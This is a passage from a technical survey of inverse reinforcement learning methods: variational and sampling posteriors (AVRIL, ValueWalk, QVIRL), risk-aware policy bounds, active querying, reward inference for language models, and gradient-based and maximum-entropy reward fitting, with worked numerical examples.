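The computation required is only one of their reasons for abandoning Q-values. They also argue that a likelihood based on Q* can produce irrational updates, in which weaker evidence for a set of parameters gives the set a higher posterior probability. Their counterexample contains an arithmetic error. It compares e⁻¹/(1 + e⁻¹) with e^(−0.5)/(1 + e^(−0.5)) and gives the values as 0.387 and 0.378. The first value should be 0.269, so the weaker evidence leads to the lower probability. In any case, the normalised Boltzmann formula is a proper probability distribution over actions, so Bayes' theorem applies to it without modification.

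### Fitting a distribution with neural networks

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, and training finds the member closest to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea in a method they call AVRIL (approximate variational reward imitation learning). One neural network outputs the mean and variance of the reward, and another outputs a single estimate of the Q-values, Q_θ. Training adjusts both networks at once to maximise

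Σ log P_θ(a|s) − KL(q‖prior) + λ Σ log q(Q_θ(s,a) − γQ_θ(s′,a′)).

The first term favours Q-values that make the expert's actions likely under the Boltzmann formula. The second penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the reward distribution q and the prior. The third ties the networks together by favouring solutions where the reward implied by the Q-values at consecutive steps is likely under q, and λ sets how strictly this holds.

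AVRIL needs no planner and, in its original form, no access to the environment, which suits it to Chan and van der Schaar's intended uses in areas such as healthcare. But *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that the Q-network has to track a reward that changes during training. Because there is only one set of Q-values, the reward distribution also has to fit them, which makes it too narrow.

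In a 3-by-3 gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found that the width of AVRIL's posterior depended almost entirely on λ. At λ = 0.1, the posterior was essentially the prior. At 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five of the nine states, where it should have been between 40 and 64, and at 0.5 it was below 0.001 in eight states. This dependence on λ may explain why Mandyam and colleagues saw the opposite fault on their 2-by-2 grid, where AVRIL's posterior was more spread out than the others.

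### Sampling Q-values

Going from a reward to Q* requires planning, but going from Q* to the reward takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′).

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) uses this in a sampler called ValueWalk. The sampler proposes Q-values, computes the reward they imply, and evaluates the prior at that reward and the likelihood at those Q-values. If rewards depend only on the state, it can propose state values instead. In the two-state world, the values V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2 imply r_A = 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 and r_B = 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.

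The prior is defined over rewards, but ValueWalk samples Q-values, so the density needs a correction factor, the determinant of the matrix that converts Q-values to rewards. This determinant changes only when the optimal policy does, and leaving it out made little difference to the samples in practice. The calculation is also easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the gradient of the posterior to propose points that are far from the current one but still probable.

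They compared its speed on three gridworlds with that of PolicyWalk and a version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals. Successive samples in a random walk resemble each other, so they measured the time per effective sample, which is the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
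| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples for 144 states would take PolicyWalk about 68 hours and ValueWalk about 13 minutes.

On the smallest grid, the expert avoided an obstacle worth −30 and ended at a goal worth 10. The posterior included mildly negative rewards for the goal, but only when other rewards were negative too. An expert may head for the goal to collect its reward or to stop losing points, and a single best-fitting reward would hide this ambiguity.

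For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q*. This version omits the determinant, and in the experiments it estimated each next-state value from the one successor recorded in the data, so its samples are only approximately from the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft, with 1 to 15 demonstrations. The baselines were AVRIL, simple imitation of the expert's actions, and energy-based distribution matching, another imitation method that learns only from recorded data. ValueWalk reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, although both were close to the expert with 15. ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on a graphics processor, whereas AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

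### A variational method that keeps the uncertainty in Q

Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines ValueWalk's reversal with AVRIL's speed. For each Q-value, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a vector that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with the others. The correlations matter because demonstrations mostly reveal differences between Q-values.

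The method treats the Q-values as jointly Gaussian, which requires three approximations. The largest of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method substitutes a Gaussian with approximately the same mean and variance. The average of the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values has no closed form either. With two actions whose Q-values differ by μ on average, with standard deviation σ_Q, the method uses

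P ≈ 1/(1 + exp(−βμ/√(1 + 3β²σ_Q²/π²))).

With β = 2 and μ = 0.5, as in the two-state world when d = 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the probability of the expert's action from 0.73 to 0.71. In continuous spaces, the method measures the distance to the prior only at sampled states and actions. It weights that distance by a coefficient the analyst must choose, so the balance between prior and evidence no longer follows from Bayes' theorem alone.

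Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL on the 100 random 64-state gridworlds described earlier, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. They gave AVRIL the environment's dynamics and tuned λ for it, but the mean distance between its reward distributions and the reference was still 1.70, against 0.49 for QVIRL. QVIRL's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, and AVRIL's in 52%. The gap was smaller for predicted actions, where QVIRL was 0.21 from the reference and AVRIL 0.25 on a scale from 0 (identical predictions) to 1 (completely different). The policy for QVIRL's mean reward scored 70.8 under the true reward, close to ValueWalk's 75.4, while AVRIL's scored −22.2, worse than random.

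In the spacecraft task and a simulated highway, QVIRL needed fewer demonstrations than the other methods to match the expert, and its results varied less between runs. The largest test used two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations each and only screen images as input. In Pong, QVIRL averaged 19.7 points, against 20.0 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single set of Q-values, and −5.2 for AVRIL. In Space Invaders, the scores were 701, 740 and 658, respectively. QVIRL gave much higher probabilities to held-out expert actions in both games. However, its predictions average over uncertainty, while the others use point estimates, which suffer more from confident mistakes. QVIRL's prior also took some care to build, because it combined several measures of image similarity whose weights the experimenters set separately for each game.

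### Several experts with different rewards

All these methods assume that the demonstrators share one reward. If half the demonstrators in the two-state world prefer A and half prefer B, a single estimate of d will be near zero, which describes neither group.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, from July 2026, gives each group of like-minded experts its own reward. Its sampler alternates two steps. The first reassigns each trajectory to an existing group or a new one. The probability of choosing an existing group is proportional to the group's size times the trajectory's likelihood under that group's reward. The probability of opening a new group, with a randomly drawn reward, is proportional to a constant α times the likelihood under that reward. The second step proposes a small change to each group's reward weights and accepts or rejects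 it much as PolicyWalk does, which again requires planning.

Suppose one group has 9 trajectories and d = 1, another has 10 trajectories and d = −1, α is 5, and the reward drawn for a possible new group has d = 0. A trajectory with the three actions from the earlier example joins the first group with probability 0.81, the second with probability 0.04 and a new one with probability 0.14.

In a 10-by-10 grid with coloured objects, the sampler perfectly separated 20 trajectories from two kinds of expert after 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds. It recovered the rewards much less accurately. After scaling to unit length, the true and recovered weights were 1.355 apart on average, close to the distance of about 1.41 between two unrelated directions. This was partly because the grid happened to contain no blue objects, which one kind of expert was supposed to seek. With three kinds of expert, the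 agreement between true and inferred groups fell to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, because the experts' behaviour overlapped.

Dividing the trajectories among eight processors cut the time for 100 sweeps from 41.15 to 8.58 seconds, which is 4.79 times faster, but agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.14. Each processor adjusts the reward weights separately, and the program treats two groups as the same only if their weights match to within 10⁻⁶, so it splits groups that belong together. With two processors, the program ran 2.76 times faster and agreement was 0.905. The paper proposes letting one process update all the weights, but does not test this.

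### Checking an approximate posterior

The feasible problem size now depends on how closely the posterior must be approximated. Ramachandran and Amir ran PolicyWalk on worlds of up to 1,000 states, although the speed comparison with ValueWalk went only up to 144 states. Approximate sampling has scaled to control tasks with a few continuous variables. QVIRL works on Atari games, using stacks of four 84-by-84 images as input, but no one has an exact posterior for an Atari game to compare its approximation with.

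Small worlds allow good checks on a sampler. Several chains started from different points should agree, and two exact samplers should produce the same distribution. On the 3-by-3 grid, a statistical comparison of ValueWalk and PolicyWalk found no significant difference in any of the nine rewards. Long runs of an exact sampler can then serve as the reference for faster methods and help test whether the chosen family of distributions is suitable. On the same grid, the posterior for the obstacle's reward was strongly skewed, and a Gaussian cannot reproduce that skew.

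Another check is to draw true rewards from the prior, simulate an expert for each, and count how often the credible intervals contain the true reward. QVIRL's 90% coverage comes from such a test, in which the learner had the correct prior and β. The result is therefore evidence that the computation works, but it doesn't show whether real demonstrators fit the model.

In large problems, researchers resort to measuring the resulting policy's score and the probability it gives to held-out expert actions. Both measures can be high even when the posterior is wrong. In the two-state world, a method could predict every action correctly and still produce a very narrow posterior for r_A + r_B, even though the demonstrations carry no information about that sum.

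## What the remaining uncertainty is used for

A user who cares only about average performance and will collect no more demonstrations needs only the mean of the posterior, because the optimal policy for the mean reward is the best on average. The spread of the posterior matters to a user who needs to know how badly a policy could do, would give up some average performance to avoid the worst outcomes, or can ask the expert for more demonstrations.

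### A bound on how much a policy loses

Brown and Niekum, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how far a policy falls short of the optimal policy for the expert's unknown reward. The policy can come from any source, including another IRL algorithm. They report its value at risk (VaR), which at level α is the loss that the policy does not exceed with posterior probability α. The procedure has four steps:

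1. Draw N rewards from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk in which the absolute feature weights always sum to 1. Without this restriction, doubling the weights would double the loss.
2. For each sampled reward Rᵢ, compute the policy's loss, Zᵢ = V*(Rᵢ) − V^π(Rᵢ), averaged over starting states.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the k-th loss, where k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉ and z is the normal quantile for the desired confidence (1.645 for 95%).

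With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, the plain estimate would be the 1,900th loss. The formula gives k = 1,916, and the extra 16 places allow for sampling error. But the formula assumes independent samples, so this allowance is too small unless N is the effective sample size.

In the two-state world, let the rewards (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) stand for d = −1, 0 and 1. An agent that starts in A, moves to B and stays there loses 1 under the first reward and nothing under the other two. After the three expert actions in the earlier example, the first reward has probability 0.036, so the 0.95-VaR is 0 and the 0.99-VaR is 1. The 0.95-VaR would still be 0 however large the loss under the first reward, because VaR doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its threshold.

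Brown and Niekum tested the 0.95-VaR bound on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight kinds of terrain, using policies learned by Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. With one demonstration, the bound averaged 0.94. An older bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.59, and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The VaR bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials.

Syed and Schapire's older bound is weak at this scale. No two cells can differ in reward by more than 1, and the discount factor was 0.9, so no policy could lose more than 10. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations and would need about 200 of them to fall below 10. But it covers every admissible reward, whereas the VaR bound depends on the prior and on β. When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time and the sampler assumed β = 50, the VaR bound often fell below the true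 loss. It stayed accurate for values of β above 1 and up to 10.

A driving simulation shows what the posterior adds to a worst-case calculation. The learner saw 100 steps of a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit a car or left the road. It then had to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 0.95-VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
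| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound puts all the reward weight on the feature whose expected total differs most between the policy and the demonstration. A car is always in a lane but collides only occasionally, so the bound rates a policy that prefers the right lane as worse than one that hits cars. The VaR bound also uses the driver's choices, which make a strong reward for any particular lane unlikely, and it ranks the policies correctly.

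### Giving up some average performance for safety

Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. Their method, BROIL, chooses the policy that maximises

λ E[ψ(π,R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π,R)],

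where ψ measures how well policy π does under reward R, and the expectation and the CVaR are both over the posterior. At λ = 1 the user is neutral about risk and gets the optimal policy for the mean reward. At λ = 0 only the worst cases count.

Suppose the learner in the two-state world knows that r_A is 0, so r_B equals d, and must choose between two policies from A. The table gives their returns, calculated using the posterior from the three expert actions and α = 0.95.

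| | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.036 | 0.234 | 0.730 | | |
| Move to B and stay | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.73 |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst 5% of outcomes for moving include all of the 0.0363 probability at d = −1 and 0.0137 of the probability at d = 0, so their average is −0.0363/0.05, or about −0.73. The learner moves if 0.69λ exceeds 0.73(1 − λ), which requires λ to be above about 0.51, and otherwise stays in A.

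The answer also depends on what ψ measures. In a second version from Brown and colleagues, ψ is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's. The demonstrator moved to B and stayed there, so that policy now scores 0 under every reward. Staying in A scores 1, 0 or −1 depending on the reward, with a mean of −0.69 and a CVaR of −1, so the learner moves to B whatever the value of λ. In a world that never ends, adding a constant to all the rewards changes every policy's return by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels this change. Without the subtraction, the worst cases may simply be rewards that are low everywhere, which no policy can avoid.

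Both effects appeared in a small grid where a single demonstration showed a preference for white cells over red ones but not how bad red was. With λ = 0 in both cases, the policy optimized for plain return took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells probably had negative rewards too, while the policy optimized with the demonstrator as the baseline avoided red completely.

For a list of sampled rewards, BROIL is a linear program. Its main variables are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state, because the return is linear in those numbers. One extra variable, σ, handles the tail through the identity

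CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)]/(1 − α) }.

A laptop solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds, not counting posterior sampling. The program requires known dynamics and a finite set of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces it with a gradient update that handles continuous states and unknown dynamics.

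How much a cautious policy gains depends on the problem. In a machine-maintenance example with no demonstrations, neglecting maintenance had a low average cost under the prior but a small chance of a very high one. The risk-neutral policy never replaced a part, and Brown and colleagues found that giving up a little expected return reduced the tail risk considerably. Bajgar and colleagues found much smaller gains on the 100 random gridworlds from the QVIRL experiments. With ValueWalk's samples, optimising the worst 10% of outcomes raised their average from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the overall mean from 112.1 to 107.7. An approximate posterior can be good enough for optimising the mean but too rough in the tail for optimising the worst outcomes. With QVIRL's approximate posterior, the average of the worst 10% rose from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the standard error, and the overall mean fell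 from 106.4 to 89.6.

### Choosing what to ask next

Many demonstrations are redundant, and an expert's time is expensive, so in active IRL the learner chooses each query. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced this approach. Their learner queries the expert's action in the state where the posterior over the expert's action probabilities has the highest entropy.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two states to show that this rule can waste questions. In the first state, the learner knows that the first action is better, but not whether its reward is 5 or 7; the alternative has a reward of 1. In the second, each of two actions has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise, so the learner may not know which is better. With β = 2, the first state has an entropy of 1 bit and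 the second 0.86, so the learner asks about the first, where it already knows which action is better. If the actions differ only in these rewards, the 1 bit is uncertainty about whether the expert picks the better action 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes asking about the states where the learned policy's VaR is highest. In its motivating example, a person puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the middle, anywhere on the table or above a particular cup, and a robot that guesses wrong will fail when the table changes. However, a large loss from one starting state may come from a decision many steps later, where a question would be more useful.

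These methods request one action at a time. For a task such as driving, a person would find it easier to drive for a while in a simulator than to label isolated snapshots. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the learner choose a starting state and request a whole trajectory. Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) had already done this with a learner that chose the starting state from which the expert's actions would have the highest total entropy. But entropy is also high where all actions are equally good. In a gridworld with a "jail" cell that no action can leave, this learner chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

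The 2025 method PAC-EIG measures information about the policy's mistakes. For each state, it labels every alternative action as no better than the learner's choice, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. It then picks the starting state whose demonstration should reveal the most about these labels. The goal is a policy that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, loses less than ε. Bajgar and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is at most

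4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²), with h = log(3)|S||A|(|A| − 1),

for |S| states and |A| actions. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had proved an earlier bound for a different algorithm, but Bajgar and colleagues present theirs as the first for an expert who makes mistakes. It is very loose. For the two-state world with β = 2 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 155,000 questions. In tests on 10-by-10 grids with two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights states by how often the policy visits them met the same ε and δ within 50.

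The improvement there came from the weighting, since unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as the VaR rule. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, the VaR rule roughly matched the new methods. For users who want the reward itself, a variant called Reward-EIG maximises information about it, and may query states the policy already avoids.

All these rules need a posterior that updates properly on new data. With Reward-EIG on random gridworlds, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk over 30 questions, while AVRIL stopped improving after 10. QVIRL also made active learning practical in the simulated spacecraft landing, where both Reward-EIG and the VaR rule clearly beat choosing questions at random.

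Some parts of the reward stay hidden wherever the expert starts, because they never affect the expert's behaviour in that environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment's dynamics instead. The method assumes a maximum-entropy expert and uses confidence sets around a single estimate rather than a Bayesian posterior. The learner first cycles through the available environments until its estimate is reliable. It then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour is most sensitive to the directions of the reward it knows least about. After the first phase, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of available environments.

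On 100 random mazes, a learner that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation did with 100. The two-phase version, which the theorem covers, caught up only after about 60. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same. Choosing between environments brought no benefit when they all carried the same information.

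### Rewards behind language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applied Bayesian IRL to language models using a variational method based on AVRIL. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) put more weight on checking the resulting distribution. They trained a baseline model to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then aimed to recover that reward solely from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one from the baseline and one from the trained version.

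The reward they infer is linear, θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of features that a fixed, pretrained encoder computes from a reply o. Each prompt is a one-step decision, so the method needs no planner. The probability that the detoxified model's reply o⁺ is preferable to the baseline's reply o⁻ is

σ(αθ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))),

the same logistic function as in the two-state world, with α in the role of β. The prior on the weights θ is Gaussian, and the approximate posterior is a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent.

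Bou and colleagues check the uncertainty by feeding in the data in rounds and measuring whether the posterior narrows. They also test prompts that are unfamiliar or contain added irrelevant keywords, on which a sound posterior should become less certain. They then train the baseline model on the inferred reward and report that toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. They found similar support in a second setting, with helpfulness as the reward.

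The unfamiliar prompts test the uncertainty most directly. A posterior normally narrows as data accumulate, even if the model of the expert is wrong, and treating the weights as independent tends to make it too narrow when one weight can compensate for another. The retraining test uses only the posterior mean, so its success supports the mean but does not test the width. The pairs show how the detoxified model differs from its baseline, so the inferred reward describes what the extra training changed and would reflect little of any objective the two models share.

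## Fitting a reward by gradient descent through the planner

Gradient-based methods adjust the parameters of a single reward until the policy it implies matches the recorded behaviour. Direct imitation instead fits the parameters of a policy to the recorded actions, and it has few examples to fit in states the expert avoids. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2012; first presented in 2007) measures success the same way as direct imitation but tunes a reward. The planner then uses that reward to compute actions for states the expert rarely visited.

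### Matching the expert's policy

The reward r_θ depends on a list of parameters θ, such as the weights of a linear reward. The loss is the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities:

J(θ) = Σ ρ_E(s) [π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]², summing over s and a.

Here π_E(a|s) is the share of the expert's visits to s in which it took action a, and ρ_E(s) is the share of its time that it spent in s. For the learner's policy π_θ, Neu and Szepesvári apply the Boltzmann formula to Q*, because a strictly optimal policy would change only in jumps. Each round has four steps:

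1. Run the planner to find Q* for the current reward, and convert it into π_θ.
2. Find the derivative of every Q-value with respect to every parameter.
3. Use the chain rule to turn these into the gradient of J.
4. Move θ a small distance against the gradient.

The chain rule in step 3 gives

∂J/∂θ_k = Σ 2ρ_E(s) [π_θ(a|s) − π_E(a|s)] ∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θ_k

∂π_θ(a|s)/∂θ_k = β π_θ(a|s) [∂Q*(s,a)/∂θ_k − Σ π_θ(b|s) ∂Q*(s,b)/∂θ_k], summing over actions b.

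An action therefore becomes more likely if increasing the parameter raises its Q-value by more than the average for that state.

In the two-state world with β = 2, the learner chooses the expert's action with probability σ(d). At the starting point r_A = r_B = 0, the probability and the loss are both 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 for r_A and −0.5 for r_B, so a step of size 1 gives r_A = −0.5 and r_B = 0.5. Now d = 1, the probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.14.

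### The derivative of Q*

Step 2 is the difficult one because Q* has kinks where the optimal policy changes. With r_A fixed at 0, if r_B is positive, an agent that moves from A to B should stay there, so Q*(A, move) = r_B. If r_B is negative, the agent should return to A at once, so Q*(A, move) = r_B/2. The slope with respect to r_B jumps from 0.5 to 1 at r_B = 0, so Q*(A, move) has no derivative there.

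Neu and Szepesvári show that such points are rare. If a unit change in θ changes any reward by at most R, it changes any Q-value by at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). By Rademacher's theorem, a function with a bounded rate of change is differentiable except on a set of measure zero, so a randomly chosen θ has probability zero of landing on a kink.

Away from the kinks, a tiny change in θ leaves an optimal policy π* optimal, so the learner can hold π* fixed while differentiating. The derivative D_k(s,a) = ∂Q*(s,a)/∂θ_k then satisfies

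D_k(s,a) = ∂r_θ(s,a)/∂θ_k + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) D_k(s′,π*(s′)), summing over s′.

This is the equation for the Q-values of π* with ∂r_θ/∂θ_k in place of the reward. The learner can solve it once for each parameter with ordinary policy-evaluation code, without further planning. For a linear reward, ∂r_θ/∂θ_k is the k-th feature, so D_k(s,a) is the expected discounted total of that feature after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. In the two-state world with d > 0, the derivative of Q*(A, move) with respect to r_B is 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, which matches the slope above.

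### When many parameters give the same policy

Adding a constant to both rewards in the two-state world does not change the policy. When the policy does change, equal steps in θ can change it by very different amounts. Increasing d from 0 to 1 raises the probability of the expert's action from 0.50 to 0.73, but increasing d from 5 to 6 raises it by only 0.004. The ordinary gradient also depends on the units of the features. Multiplying a feature by 10 makes the derivative for its weight ten times as large and gives each unit of weight ten times the effect on the reward, so the same step size changes the reward 100 times as much.

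The natural gradient, which Amari described in 1998, measures a step's length by how far it moves the policy. Let H be the matrix of derivatives of every action probability with respect to every parameter. A small step Δ changes the policy by a squared distance of about ΔᵀGΔ, where G = HᵀH. The learner moves in the direction −G⁺∇J instead of −∇J, where G⁺ is the generalised inverse of G. This inverse exists even when some parameter directions have no effect on the policy, and the step has no component in those directions.

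In the two-state world, a sufficiently small natural-gradient step of size α therefore always closes a fraction α of the gap between the learner's probability and 1. The ordinary gradient nearly stalls when d is far from zero in either direction. The natural gradient also requires computing and inverting G, and large steps can overshoot because G describes the policy only near the current θ.

### Gridworld errors and the scale of the features

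Neu and Szepesvári tested their method on 10-by-10 grids where each move succeeded 70% of the time. The reward was a random combination of five features, and the learner saw 10 optimal trajectories of 100 steps. They compared three versions of the gradient method with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm, which solves a quadratic program in each round. The table gives the mean squared policy error J, measured against the expert's true policy.

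| Features | Natural gradient | Adaptive steps (RPROP) | Plain gradient | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| Perturbed with noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The plain gradient has the lowest error on the original features in this table. When Neu and Szepesvári varied the amount of training data on those features, the plain gradient did best with small samples, but the natural gradient overtook it with larger ones. They made the transformed features by applying a random invertible matrix to the originals, so the learner could still express the true reward exactly. In principle this transformation should not affect the natural gradient, so its error probably fell from 0.0051 to 0 because of different samples or starting points. The perturbed features had noise as large as half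 of each feature's maximum, so the learner could no longer express the true reward exactly. The errors varied widely between runs, and the max-margin algorithm's deviation on the original features was 0.1476, three times its mean error. But Neu and Szepesvári scored that algorithm on the best policy it found in 100 rounds, which favoured it.

They also tested the natural gradient on a sailing problem, where a boat has to cross a small lake in shifting wind. The true weights ranged from −1 to −100,000. The natural gradient again clearly beat max-margin, this time measured by the share of states where the learned policy differed from the optimal one.

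They trace the max-margin algorithm's weakness to a hidden assumption about the scale of the features. Suppose that both features have the same true weight, that the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1), and that the learner's are (−0.01, 1). The learner then achieves 99% of the expert's value. If the first feature's true weight is instead 200 times the second's, the expert's value is still proportional to 1, but the learner's is proportional to 1 − 200 × 0.01 = −1. A small difference in feature expectations can therefore mean a large loss in value.

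This shows that the analyst needs to know the learner's units roughly, which is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem because the theorem limits the size of the true weights in those units. Policy matching avoids the problem because action probabilities have no units, but it also ignores how serious each mistake is. For example, a wrong turn that wastes a second and a wrong turn off a cliff add equally to J if the expert visits the two states equally often.

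### From squared error to likelihood

The squared error can be replaced by the log-likelihood of the recorded actions, Σ log π_θ(aᵢ|sᵢ). Its gradient for the Boltzmann policy uses the same derivatives of Q*:

β Σ [∂Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)/∂θ_k − Σ π_θ(b|sᵢ) ∂Q*(sᵢ,b)/∂θ_k].

Adding the log of a prior gives the objective that Choi and Kim climb to find the MAP estimate.

When the current reward is badly wrong, the log-likelihood has a much steeper slope than the squared error. At d = −5 in the two-state world with β = 2, the learner gives the expert's action a probability of 0.007. The slope of the squared error with respect to d is only 0.026 in size, because the probability barely changes with d there. The slope of the log-likelihood is 0.993 per action, close to its maximum, which it approaches as the learner gives the expert's action less probability.

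### The maximum-entropy gradient

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed a model of the expert for which the gradient is much simpler. When transitions are deterministic, the model gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions are random, it relies on an approximation. The causal-entropy version (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

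In the causal version with β = 1, the expert's values satisfy

Q(s,a) = r_θ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over a,

and the policy is π_θ(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). The logarithm replaces the maximum in the usual definition of V*, so these values have no kinks.

The gradient follows in three steps. Weight the log-probability of the action at time t by γᵗ, and suppose for the moment that transitions are deterministic. Since log π_θ = Q − V, the log-likelihood of a trajectory is

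Σ γᵗ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗ [r_θ(s_t,a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)].

Each V(s_{t+1}) cancels with the next term in the sum, leaving Σ γᵗ r_θ(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀). When transitions are random, the cancellation holds on average over the expert's trajectories but not within each one.

Next, the derivative of V(s) is the average of the derivatives of Q(s,a), weighted by π_θ(a|s). Substituting this into the equation for Q gives Neu and Szepesvári's fixed-point equation again, with π_θ in place of the optimal policy. For a linear reward, the derivative of V(s₀) is therefore μ(π_θ), the learner's feature expectations. The derivative of the expert's total reward is μ_E, so

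∇L(θ) = μ_E − μ(π_θ).

The learner raises the weight of each feature that the expert accumulates more of than the learner does, and lowers the other weights. In the two-state world, a learner with d = 0 acts at random and has feature expectations (1.5, 0.5), while the expert has (1, 1). The gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), so r_A falls and r_B rises.

The gradient is zero when the learned policy's feature expectations match the expert's, which is Abbeel and Ng's condition. Many policies can satisfy it, and maximum-entropy IRL selects the one with the most random action choices. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising the expected likelihood under a linear reward and maximising entropy subject to matching features are dual problems with the same optimal value. The reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers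 on the matching constraints.

The entropy principle makes the policy unique but not necessarily the reward, though *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents it as a way to obtain a unique reward. In the two-state world, the two components of the gradient always sum to zero, so gradient ascent leaves r_A + r_B at its initial value.

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the linear reward with a neural network. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the reward of one state is the expert's visits to that state minus the learner's expected visits. In each round, the network computes a reward for every state, the planner finds the maximum-entropy policy, and a forward pass through the MDP gives the expected visits. Backpropagation then sends the difference in visits through the network to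 update its weights. If the expert visits a cell three times and the learner's expected count is one, the network receives an error signal of 2 for that cell.

Wulfmeier and colleagues report that the method matched the best existing methods on a standard benchmark and beat them on one with a more irregular reward. Convolutional layers let the network learn spatial features from raw input. Unlike with a Gaussian process, the time needed to compute a new state's reward does not depend on the number of demonstrations.

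### An expert who never errs

If the expert in the two-state world never makes a mistake, the likelihood has no maximum. The log-likelihood of each action is log σ(βγd), which rises towards zero as d grows but never reaches it. Gradient ascent therefore keeps increasing d, and the final value depends on the step size and when the analyst stops. The squared error has the same problem.

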